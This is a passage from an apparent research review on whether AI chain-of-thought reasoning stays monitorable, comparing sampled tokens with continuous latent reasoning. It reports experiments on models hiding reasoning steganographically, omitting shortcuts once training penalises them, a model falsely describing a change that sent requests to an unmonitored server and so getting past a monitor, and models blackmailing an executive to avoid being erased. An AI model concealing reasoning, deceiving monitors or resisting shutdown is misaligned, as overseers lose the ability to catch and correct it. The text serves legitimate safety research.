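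Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to reason in an obvious code almost immediately and to hide supplied values within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps, it had reached only 69% accuracy on concealed reasoning, where guessing would give 50%.

Schulz and colleagues also trained models to imitate correct examples, so the models did not have to discover the method themselves. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to record 95% of the values correctly when the hidden task was a running sum. Guessing would get 33% of the values right.

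| Model | Hiding supplied values | Reasoning under cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,000 | Not reached in 10,000 (39%) |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not reached in 21,000 (52%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not reached in 2,000 (36%) |

Concealed reasoning became much easier when the ordinary request was a packing problem, in which the model tries several combinations of items and keeps the best. It hardly matters which combinations the model tries, so the text contains many free choices. From examples alone, GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 steps of a hidden calculation correctly and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% without the hidden notes. The other eight models failed. With reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the task in about 20 steps,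 and a 397-billion-parameter one learned it even when only the final answer was rewarded.

To check whether the trained models were using their hidden notes, Schulz and colleagues changed one recorded value partway through. Some models carried the error forward and others lost track, but beyond the first few steps none recovered the true values.

Paraphrasing would probably not help with the packing problem, because the combinations a model tried are part of the text's meaning and a paraphrase would keep them. Schulz and colleagues warn that AI agents make many similarly arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program.

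Schulz and colleagues suggest that concealed reasoning is hard because the model has to read the last hidden value, update it, disguise the result and write sensible text, all in one forward pass. If they are right, models that can do more in a single pass may get better at concealment. Their experiments don't rule this out, because they tested the leading models only with prompts, the weakest of their three methods.

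### Control over the chain of thought

To hide reasoning in its chain of thought, a model needs to control how it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. A model's CoT controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

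The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Control was somewhat better in larger models and worse in longer chains of thought. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

By September, this had changed. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the share that followed the instruction was 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because short ones are easier to control. In AISI's tests, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%, again with much less control over long stretches of reasoning. Cheng (2026), in a series of LessWrong posts titled *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model, and that nobody noticed this at its release because CoT-Control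 did not exist yet.

A model's ability to control the style of its sampled text does not show that it can conceal reasoning there. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra described sunlight on a desk and a mug by a window, then answered correctly. The question only required Astra to recall a name, so the text did not need to contain any reasoning.

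OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on math problems that it could solve only by writing between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. While working on a software task, Astra had to solve one of these problems and hide the numerical answer in its code. It could solve the problems, but the monitor detected the math every time. When the math was a side task, Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve as its main task.

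OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't reason steganographically. The test supports this for Astra as released, but the monitor was set to look for irrelevant math, which stands out in a software project. OpenAI also relied on prompting, and Schulz and colleagues found that training could produce concealed reasoning where prompting had failed.

### Leaving things out

If a model can leave something out of its sampled text, it can keep it from a monitor without using a code. Omission sends no hidden information through the tokens, so the entropy bound doesn't limit it, and paraphrasing the text can't restore what was left out.

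OpenAI attributes most of the fall in Astra's monitorability to shorter, less informative chains of thought. When Astra wrote more, monitors mostly did as well as they had with Sol, though they still did worse in a few tests, including one on destructive actions. In a test with impossible coding tasks, Astra could make its cheating harder to spot when OpenAI asked it to, but not easier.

Training can accidentally teach a model to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning. According to a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while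 signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so a monitor would still have been of some use. But someone who counted only the mentions would have thought that cheating was falling.

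OpenAI had described the same danger in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring* found that mild pressure from a monitor made agents behave better, but too much taught them to hide their intentions and keep cheating. Not penalizing the reasoning directly may not be enough to prevent this. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a model trained to give safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces that reasoning. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem, and together the remedies improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

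### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers could instead reward a model for writing more of what an overseer needs. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the mutual information between a chain of thought c and an output y. For a given prompt x, this is

I(c; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, c)

If an agent cheats on half its coding tasks and nothing in the prompt indicates which ones, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it cheated on a given task. The chain of thought provides the whole bit if it always makes clear whether the agent cheated, and none if it looks the same either way. In the second case, a monitor that reads only the prompt and the chain can do no better than guess.

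The paper shows that nonzero mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to work, because the monitor may fail to extract the information or may misjudge what it extracts. One of the paper's training methods rewards chains that help a monitor reach the right verdict, which requires labeled examples of the behavior. The other rewards mutual information directly, without labels. It kept models from obscuring their reasoning even when they were also trained against a monitor.

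The method without labels could reward concealment, because a chain written in a secret code could predict the output perfectly and earn the same reward as one in plain English. Rewarding the monitor's accuracy avoids this, but only for behavior that someone has thought to label. A model could learn to report cheating on tests and still omit any mention of copying its own weights.

Some models become more monitorable early in reinforcement learning without any special reward. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that this depends heavily on the training data, including how varied it is and whether it contains instruction-following tasks. Changing the data may therefore be a safer way to improve monitorability than rewarding the reasoning itself, though developers would have to check the effect for each training run.

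### Innocent notes for a harmful plan

A model can also write notes that fit its assigned job and work out only the harmful step in its hidden states, as in the earlier build system example. Because such notes contain no hidden message, paraphrasing has nothing to remove and the entropy bound doesn't apply.

Something close to this happened in one of OpenAI's sabotage tests. OpenAI gave Astra step-by-step instructions for sending a model's requests to a server that nobody was monitoring. Astra carried them out during real benchmark work and described the change as a limited, permitted test. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions accepted this false description and did not rate the change as suspicious enough to flag.

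Each harmful step between the notes must still be short enough for the model to work out without writing it down, but the whole plan could be long, since the model could return to its notes many times and take one short step each time. OpenAI's math test can't measure this risk, because the math was unrelated to the software project. A better test would choose harmful tasks that need the same facts as the assigned job, delete everything a monitor flags as suspicious from the reasoning as the model writes it, and count how often the model still completes the harmful task.

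A narrow channel makes it difficult to hide a long calculation, but this depends on the tokens being ordinary language as well as discrete. In Abstract Chain-of-Thought, an overseer can't tell which of the 64 invented tokens would be out of place, so all 6 bits of each token can carry reasoning that nobody can read. A Coconut model has even more room to hide reasoning and doesn't have to keep any text readable. A model that reasons in ordinary words can hide a long calculation only if it also writes a sensible account of something else, which most models have so far failed to learn. However, it can leave out a short harmful step or write down a useful fact without that skill.

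## What resampling and editing a step make possible

The last of the four claims for sampling was that overseers can resample or replace any step and see whether the outcome changes. This would help even if the chain of thought leaves things out, because overseers could test their guesses about which sentences mattered by rerunning the model from those sentences, which they can't do by reading alone.

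### Restoring a run from its text

To rerun a model from the middle of its reasoning, an overseer has to restore the model's state at that point. In a standard transformer, the weights and the tokens so far determine the KV cache, so the model will recompute it when the overseer feeds the recorded tokens back in. The overseer doesn't need the random numbers used in sampling, because the log already contains the sampled tokens.

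With such a log, an overseer can restore a finished run, branch it by sampling new continuations from any token, or reset it by discarding everything after a suspicious step. The log has to include the prompt and any tool outputs. Resetting the model doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Feeding vectors back makes this harder but not always impossible. A Coconut model without added noise computes the same thoughts whenever it gets the same prompt, so in principle the prompt and the number of thoughts are enough to recompute them. The full-bandwidth transformer's feedback vectors likewise depend only on its weights and earlier tokens. But the overseer has to rerun these models one step at a time, whereas a standard transformer can process all the recorded tokens at once.

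Rounding can also prevent an overseer from recomputing continuous thoughts exactly. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, evaluated the same chess-playing model twice and got 61% and then 58% legal moves, apparently because low-precision calculations ran in a different order. Rounding can't alter the recorded steps when an overseer replays tokens, but a recomputed continuous thought passes any small difference on to the next one, so an exact copy requires the saved vectors.

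If the developer adds noise to the thoughts, the log must include either the noise or the resulting vectors. If the model keeps vectors from earlier conversations or receives them from other agents, the log must include those too. DiffusionGemma can restart from text between blocks, but restoring a half-finished block would require its draft tokens and their vectors.

Storing 10,000 of the largest hidden states described earlier, at 16 kilobytes each, would take about 164 megabytes, compared with 22 kilobytes for 10,000 tokens. That is manageable, but it is harder to know what to replace a vector with when editing a step.

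### Estimating the effect of a sentence

Suppose a model writes "The backup is probably out of date" and later deletes the backup. To test whether the sentence mattered, an overseer restarts the model 100 times from just before it, each time having the model write something else and continue to the end. The overseer also runs the model 100 times from just after the original sentence. If the model deletes the backup in 80 of the 100 runs with the sentence and 30 of the 100 without it, the sentence raises the deletion rate by an estimated 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38 to 62 points.

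Some of the replacements will repeat the original in other words. If half of them did, and those led to deletion 80% of the time, the rate without the sentence would appear to be 55% and its effect only 25 points. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore drop replacements whose meaning is too close to the original, using a model that scores how similar two sentences are. They define the importance of a sentence S as

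D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced by something different) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

This measure comes to 0.58 nats for the backup example. Unlike the difference in percentage points, it works when there are many possible answers, but it doesn't show which answer the sentence made more likely.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten competition math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or reversed an earlier step had more effect on the answer than those that recalled facts or calculated.

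An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, ranked calculations highest. It misses sentences that matter because of what they lead the model to do later. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20, which is one too many because the first digit's leading zero doesn't count. At sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which gave 419,430 and eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer jumped at sentence 13. Forcing an answer there didn't reveal the jump because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

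The average solution was 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens long. If the continuations were about as long as the text they replaced, analyzing every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens per solution.

### Content that returns

A model can also write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using a test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to erase it and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

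When a sentence's idea came back, they resampled from the point where it reappeared and counted how many rounds it took to get rid of it, a number they call the sentence's resilience. They then estimated each sentence's effect using only continuations in which its idea never returned.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", usually disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling. Removing them barely changed the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had more effect on the outcome. Under the simpler measure, which doesn't account for removed content coming back, every kind of sentence had roughly the same importance.

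An overseer who read only these chains of thought might have concluded that the models blackmailed people to survive. Macar and colleagues think the survival statements were more like rationalizations, though they note that their method can't rule out a motive the models never wrote down. The high scores for planning sentences may also be partly circular, because a continuation that never again mentions a plan to blackmail someone is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever made the model drop the plan.

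### Handwritten edits

Writing a replacement sentence by hand would take less computation than resampling to get one. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested a pause. They wrote some by hand, took some from other models or from the same model in a different chain of thought, and got some by resampling the model at that point until it wrote something with the intended meaning.

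On average, the handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed how often the models blackmailed. The models' own alternatives had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The table shows, in percent, how the models reacted in the text just after each insertion.

| Scenario and source of the sentence | Ignored it | Acknowledged it | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 |
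| Blackmail, model's own | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 |
| Whistleblowing, handwritten | 14.0 | 7.5 | 78.5 |
| Whistleblowing, model's own | 7.1 | 5.5 | 87.4 |
| Math, handwritten | 9.2 | 26.2 | 64.7 |
| Math, model's own | 32.3 | 12.6 | 55.1 |

A model can easily ignore a sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings. After the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", one model went on discussing who held the keycard to the server room. An overseer who saw this might wrongly conclude that doubts the model writes itself never affect what it does.

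In a standard transformer, the same words in the same place have the same effect whether the model or a person wrote them. The difference must therefore come from the choice of words. Resampling finds sentences that suit the context, but these may also raise more specific objections than a stock phrase does, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. On math problems, the models were less likely to ignore a person's sentences than their own, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on context.

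### Moving reasoning to another prompt

Because the text determines the model's state, an overseer can also move part of a chain of thought to a different prompt. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted longer and longer parts of each chain of thought under the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each part.

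The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Hinted chains of thought also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. The hint apparently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, so a monitor looking for a single false statement might find nothing.

The test works because the model recomputes its cache from the new prompt, so only the words carry over from the hinted run. A continuous thought copied from that run could contain the hint itself. If the model then gave the hinted answer, an overseer couldn't tell whether the hint had biased the reasoning or been copied over in the vector.

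### Editing a continuous thought

An overseer can use an ordinary model's token probabilities to see what else the model might have written at each step. Coconut doesn't indicate which other vectors would have been plausible, so researchers have to choose a replacement themselves, such as a vector of zeros, an average of other thoughts or random noise. If the answer changes, the original thought may have held something the model needed, or the replacement may have been strange enough to disrupt the model.

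Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one of six continuous thoughts with zeros in Coconut and CODI models of up to 4 billion parameters. This changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to grade-school math questions in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. Larger models were less affected, and some steps mattered much more than others. In the two cases where they compared six kinds of replacement, the same steps tended to matter most, though the size of the effect varied.

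Li and colleagues also traced how changing one step affected later ones. In written reasoning, each step mostly influenced the next, while in continuous reasoning the influence often skipped steps, sometimes going directly from an early thought to the last. Earlier thoughts in continuous reasoning may therefore still influence the answer after a middle thought is edited. But for written reasoning, they changed the hidden state at the end of each step, not the words, so the comparison doesn't measure how well editing text works.

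Kshirsagar's chess study shows how much the replacement matters. Kshirsagar tested a model based on Qwen3-14B, with four continuous thoughts, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded legal, strong moves. The table gives the percentage of its moves that were legal.

| Treatment of the thoughts | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
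| Replaced with one average thought | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Replaced with random vectors of normal size | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Replaced with padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Replaced with zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

Replacing the thoughts with random vectors made no statistically significant difference, and removing them altogether lowered performance by only two points in the larger test. The zeros must have hurt performance mainly because they were unlike any input the model had received before, rather than because the thoughts were essential. The thoughts also varied little from board to board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992. Kshirsagar concludes that the model didn't depend on their content, and that reinforcement learning improved its play by changing the weights.

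However, this model was an easy case for that conclusion. Its thoughts replaced only the first two of five sections of written analysis. It still wrote the other three before choosing a move, and could have made up for the missing thoughts there. It also matched the chess engine's best move only about 10% of the time, roughly as often as randomly chosen legal moves would, so there may have been little useful reasoning to disrupt.

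Kshirsagar contrasts this with Switch, a math model that its developers tested in a similar way. On problems that Switch had solved using continuous thoughts, replacing those thoughts with zeros reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%. Skipping them lowered it by 19 points, and replacing them with random vectors of normal size lowered it by 9.5. The developers concluded that the thoughts helped produce the answers. Because they tested only problems the model had solved, any disturbance could only lower the score, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the drop ranged from 9.5 to 66.7 points depending on the replacement.

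### Adding noise to create alternatives

Researchers can make continuous reasoning vary by adding noise. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this, adding random numbers to each thought and randomly switching off parts of the network. With 16 attempts per problem, one Llama-based model solved 64.9% of grade-school math problems at least once, compared with 44.5% in a single run without noise. A larger model gained only 1.7 points on harder math.

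The runs differ, but nothing shows how likely the model was to take any of these paths. The researcher also chooses the amount of noise, and the settings that worked for models built on GPT-2 were more than ten times as large as those for models built on Llama. With too little noise, a thought would seem to have no alternatives, and with too much, any step could appear fragile.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GTS*, found that heavy noise was often useless. When they switched off half the units in one part of a Coconut model, even the best of 32 attempts was, on average, less favorable to the correct answer than the undisturbed run. They then trained a small network to choose a distribution of noise for each thought. This gives every alternative a probability density, but they rewarded the network for finding correct answers. Its samples therefore show which changes help the model succeed,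 and these may not be the alternatives the model would otherwise have considered.

Soft tokens make it easier to find plausible alternatives because they start from the model's own token probabilities. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that without noise, a chain of soft tokens tends to follow the path greedy decoding would take. Where Butt and colleagues added noise to the finished average of embeddings, Wu and colleagues add it to the scores of the individual tokens, so that token k gets the weight

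wₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

where pₖ is the model's probability for the token and each g is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. If the model gives "ask" a probability of 0.6 and "delete" 0.4, one draw might produce a blend of 90% "ask" and 10% "delete", and the next 20% and 80%. As τ approaches zero, each blend becomes a single token, chosen with exactly the model's probabilities.

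According to *SofT-GRPO* (2025), this kind of noise also keeps soft tokens closer to the embeddings the model learned in training than other kinds do. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes how to calculate the probability density of a whole chain by recording each noisy score and working out the noise behind it. An overseer could therefore draw alternatives that reflect the model's uncertainty and compare where they lead, much as with sampled tokens. The overseer would still have to choose the method's settings. When Kshirsagar used Gumbel noise to select a token at each thought, one setting produced almost no variation and another produced incoherent text.

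Resampling doesn't require readable steps, so it would also work on the invented tokens of Abstract Chain-of-Thought. Sampling is therefore useful here even without natural language. But the overseer couldn't easily tell whether a replacement meant the same as the original, or which alternatives expressed doubt.

### From analysis to prevention

In all these experiments, researchers analyzed the reasoning after the fact. Macar and colleagues say that resampling currently takes too much computation for real-time monitoring. It can also miss rare behavior. If a model takes an action in one of every 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 100 continuations won't include it.

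To prevent harm, an overseer has to intervene before the model acts, for example by having a monitor check each proposed action and resample any that look suspicious. This works best when the model rarely chooses the harmful action. If it chooses that action 5% of the time, resampling once will usually avoid it, but if it does so 98% of the time, the new sample will almost certainly be harmful too. Even then, resampling the reasoning could help an investigator find out where the plan came from.

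An overseer can also resample the final action of a Coconut model, because the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. But unless noise is added to the model's continuous thoughts, they are the same on every attempt, and only the answer can vary. When the reasoning is sampled too, a new attempt can reach a different plan, which may be better or worse.

### A choice that the prompt doesn't determine

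To compare interventions fairly, researchers need a step whose effect they know in advance. They could ask a model to choose a number from 1 to 9 at the start of its reasoning, use it in a calculation too long to do without intermediate steps, and report only the result. Each number would give a different result, so the researchers could tell which one the model had used.

They would reuse the earlier four-way comparison between words, invented tokens, soft tokens and continuous thoughts, adding Gumbel noise to the soft tokens and learned noise to the continuous thoughts. For each version, they would first redraw the step that contains the choice, then replace it with the same step from a run that used a different number, and finally replace it with something from outside, such as a handwritten sentence or an average vector. A successful replacement would produce the correct result for the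 new number, while a disruptive one would produce a result that matches none of the nine.

In a second round, the model would choose between a permitted and a forbidden way of finishing a coding task. Researchers would remove the step where the model chose the forbidden way and count how often it chose it again. Every version would get the same computing budget.

If the continuous thoughts produced as many valid alternatives as words did, and removed choices were as unlikely to return, overseers could give up sampled reasoning and still do this kind of analysis, provided they saved the vectors. If invented tokens did as well as words but continuous thoughts did worse, the advantage would come from sampling discrete tokens. If only words worked well, the advantage would depend on natural language.

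## What the sampling step costs in capability

Sampled tokens give overseers a record they can replay, resample and edit. But a company that continues to have its models reason this way may end up with a weaker model or a larger computing bill, and if the disadvantage is large, competition will push it to stop.

### Why tokens might waste computation

Hao and colleagues developed Coconut partly because a model spends nearly the same amount of computation on every token, although some tokens are much harder to choose than others. In "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408", each word of "so the total is" takes a full pass through the model but seems to add nothing to the calculation. Hao and colleagues also cite brain-imaging studies in which people's language areas stayed largely inactive while they reasoned.

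Vegesna and Dahal (2026), of the research lab Q Labs, point out in *Computational depth is all you need* that leading models still have about 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years ago, while companies have scaled up reasoning at the time of use by a factor of 10,000. They object that written reasoning loses information at each step and ties the model to human language, when training might find a better way to represent the problem. They still recommend scaling written reasoning alongside depth, so that models stay monitorable, until researchers get good at putting latent reasoning into words.

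These arguments don't show how much computation tokens waste. A model may not use much of the information that sampling discards, and capable models can do hidden computation during the passes that produce filler words.

### Coconut against written reasoning

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and the harder ProsQA. The table gives accuracy and the average number of steps, counting continuous thoughts, written tokens and the answer. It omits the step counts for pause tokens because they don't include the pauses.

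| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9%, 25.0 steps | 98.8%, 92.5 steps | 77.5%, 49.4 steps |
| Coconut | 34.1%, 8.2 steps | 99.8%, 9.0 steps | 97.0%, 14.2 steps |
| Coconut's training with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5%, 2.2 steps | 93.8%, 3.0 steps | 76.7%, 8.2 steps |

On GSM8K, Coconut used a third as many steps as written reasoning but scored 8.8 points lower. On ProsQA, it scored 19.5 points higher. But a model trained in the same stages with fixed pause tokens did almost as well on ProsQA without feeding back any hidden states, so the training probably produced most of that gain. The continuous thoughts clearly helped only in math, where written reasoning still scored higher.

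Later latent methods have narrowed the gap with written reasoning in math but not closed it. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared several on four sets of arithmetic problems. With GPT-2, written reasoning averaged 45.2% and the best fully latent method 38.7%. With a billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 52.8% and 46.7%. The latent methods used less than half as many steps as written reasoning.

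Zhou and colleagues also built a hybrid that writes about a fifth of the tokens, mostly numbers and other informative ones, and replaces the rest with continuous thoughts. On Qwen3-1.7B, written reasoning averaged 71.3% accuracy and Coconut 62.0%. Writing the most informative fifth of the tokens gave 65.4%, while writing the least informative fifth gave 62.1%. So some tokens matter much more than others. But accuracy generally rose as the model wrote a larger share of its tokens, which suggests that the less informative ones also helped.

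### Soft tokens and token pairs

Soft Thinking, which feeds back a weighted average of token embeddings, doesn't reliably shorten reasoning. *SofT-GRPO* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 10,033 steps with ordinary tokens and 10,482 with soft ones across five math benchmarks. The model used 28% fewer steps with soft tokens on one of the easier benchmarks but more on the hardest. Reinforcement learning with ordinary tokens cut the average to 5,298 steps while keeping the sampling step.

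Butt and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to reason in soft tokens, with chains hundreds of tokens long. According to *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), these were Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best results came from training with soft tokens and then sampling ordinary tokens at inference. A company could therefore benefit from soft-token training and still deploy a model that samples every step.

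*SuperThoughts* (Xiong, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes while keeping the tokens. A small learned component merges the embeddings of two tokens into one input. The main model predicts the next token, and an added one-layer module predicts the one after it. The input to the next pass depends only on those two tokens, so the text is still the only thing that returns to the first layer.

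The added module sometimes guesses badly. If it gives its top choice a probability below a threshold, such as 99.9%, the program rejects the guess and has the main model predict that token in another pass. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, with accuracy followed by the average number of reasoning steps in correct solutions.

| Model | One token per pass | Always two tokens | Two tokens when confident |
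|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 72.4%, 494 | 55.6%, 230 | 73.0%, 315 |
| 7 billion | 83.0%, 539 | 72.4%, 252 | 81.0%, 335 |
| 14 billion, not specialized in math | 78.0%, 506 | Not reported | 77.4%, 316 |

Always producing two tokens per step lowered accuracy sharply, though less in the larger model. Producing the second token only when confidence was high lowered accuracy little or not at all. In a separate timing test on the 14-billion-parameter model, taking 33% fewer steps cut running time by 28%. A company can therefore save computation on some easily predicted tokens without switching to continuous thoughts.

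### Returning the hidden state with the token

The full-bandwidth transformer gives the most direct estimate of how much capability is lost in the sampling step, because it keeps the token and also feeds back the hidden state that sampling would discard. Wang and colleagues trained billion-parameter versions and compared them with standard transformers of the same size.

The full-bandwidth models processed some of the training text two or three times, so training them on 200 billion tokens took as much compute as ordinary training on 256 billion. The table includes this extra compute. The scores are average percentages across two math and two coding benchmarks, measured after the models had been trained to follow instructions.

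| Model and training text | Pretraining cost, in billions of tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 200 billion | 200 | 45.3 | | |
| Full-bandwidth, 200 billion | 256 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| Standard, 400 billion | 400 | 50.0 | | |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion | 512 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 52.4 |
| Standard, 1 trillion | 1,000 | 52.4 | | |

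With feedback on, the smaller full-bandwidth run nearly matched a standard model trained on twice as much text. If the larger one processed each prompt twice, it matched the trillion-token model. Instruction tuning and training on longer texts used three passes throughout, which added compute. With those stages included, the standard model used about 1.35 times as much training compute as the full-bandwidth model in the first comparison, and 1.8 times as much in the second.

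Not all of this advantage depends on the feedback, because almost half of the 4.3-point gain in the 200-billion-token run remained when the model generated text with feedback off. Extra training compute may explain that remaining part. At 400 billion tokens, switching feedback on added only 0.8 points, or 2.2 with the second pass over the prompt. Differences this small could easily change in a repeated run.

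Feedback also often shortened the reasoning of models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the written solutions used in that training taught the models to spell everything out again.

### Looped and deeper models

Q Labs has reported larger gains, but they come from adding depth to models that still sample ordinary tokens. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) measured how much more compute a standard transformer needs to predict text as well as each of their designs. The table gives this ratio for runs of about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Each design also normalizes the hidden state between groups of layers and adds back an early layer's output.

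| Design | Compute advantage |
|---|---|
| No extra depth | 1.25 |
| Middle layers run twice | About 1.26 (calculated) |
| Middle layers run twice, then four times later in training | 1.36 |
| The same growth in depth, with separate weights for each round | 1.55 |

Running the same layers twice added almost nothing beyond the first change. The best design was a deeper transformer without loops, with the extra layers added partway through training. These results are therefore better evidence about how much capability a model loses from a cap on depth than about how much it loses from sampling.

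Vegesna and Dahal round the measured advantage to 1.6 and project that it will reach 3.1 at 10²⁶ operations. They fitted curves to runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and the curves imply that the advantage grows by about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute. Chen and colleagues checked the fit with a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, which did slightly better than predicted. They put its advantage at 1.8, but they estimated the standard model's performance at that scale from the fitted curve. The 3.1 figure assumes that the trend continues through a further 80,000-fold increase in compute.

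Looping layers mainly saves memory for weights. Raschka explains that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation and cache as running 44 different layers once. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B stopped at two rounds because more rounds brought small gains and made training slower and less stable. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in models that already feed hidden states forward. An extra pass between tokens recovered 67% to 81% of the benefit of doubling the number of layers, with about 48% fewer parameters.

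Looping may become more attractive as companies run out of new text. When Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, adding parameters took 2.2 times as much compute as adding loops to reach the same result, because the looped models overfitted less.

Looped models can also combine facts in ways that ordinary models can't in a single pass. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented facts and asked questions similar to "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" Models that ran four layers at least twice could combine pairs of facts they had never seen combined. An ordinary eight-layer model could not, because it had stored some facts only in its early layers and needed them in later ones. But these models had to answer immediately. An ordinary model that could write "John Lennon"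 first would send that name back through every layer.

### Tokens as error correction

Choosing a token can make reasoning more reliable because it removes small errors. Suppose a model tracks a whole number as a continuous value, and each step adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 steps, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1.0. If the model rounds only at the end, it gets the wrong number about 62% of the time. If it rounds after every step, it gets the wrong number only when a single error exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations. That happens about once in 1.7 million steps, so the chance of any mistake in 100 steps is about 1 in 17,000.

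A token works similarly, because a slightly disturbed hidden state usually leads to the same token, whose embedding is exact. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, analyze what happens without this correction. If each step multiplies existing errors by L and adds noise with variance σ² to each of d numbers, the expected squared error after M steps is

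dσ² (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

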